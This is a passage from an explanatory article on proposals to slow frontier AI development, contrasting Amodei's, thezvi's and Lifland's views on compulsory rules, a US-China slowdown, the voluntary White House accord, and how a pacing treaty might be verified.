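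Agreement among AI developers to limit their progress won't be easy to reach. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, an October newsletter, predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to pace its own technology, let alone get every frontier developer to agree. Competitors that make such an agreement may also break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants governments involved. He now argues that rules must be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

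A law would work only as well as it was enforced. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of Amodei's proposals but worries that companies could satisfy the rules on paper without becoming safer. He also says that evaluators still don't have the same access as employees at either Anthropic or OpenAI, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Joy predicted this conflict between outside access and trade secrets in 2000.

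### Would an American law be enough?

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. If they were a year behind and didn't slow down, American companies could slow down by about a year in total before losing their lead. Amodei wants to protect that lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China, while seeking cooperation on safety.

Lifland thinks the lead is far too short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He therefore considers an international agreement "likely required". He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume research but go as slowly as they could without falling behind.

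The two men disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI. The American lead might provide one extra year, but no plausible lead would provide ten. Amodei also has other reasons for opposing a pause, including AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. So thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country and company, because if he wouldn't, China isn't the real obstacle to one.

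So far the two governments have agreed to much less than either man wants. They are setting up a hotline to report AI incidents, which might keep an accident from becoming a military crisis but wouldn't slow AI development. In the United States, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Amodei says it recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators, but it is voluntary, so it can't stop a company that decides to move faster.

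A treaty that limited the pace of progress would need better checks than the biological weapons treaty has. Inspectors could look for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. But a software-driven intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms running on chips that a country had already declared, and inspectors would find those algorithms much harder to detect.
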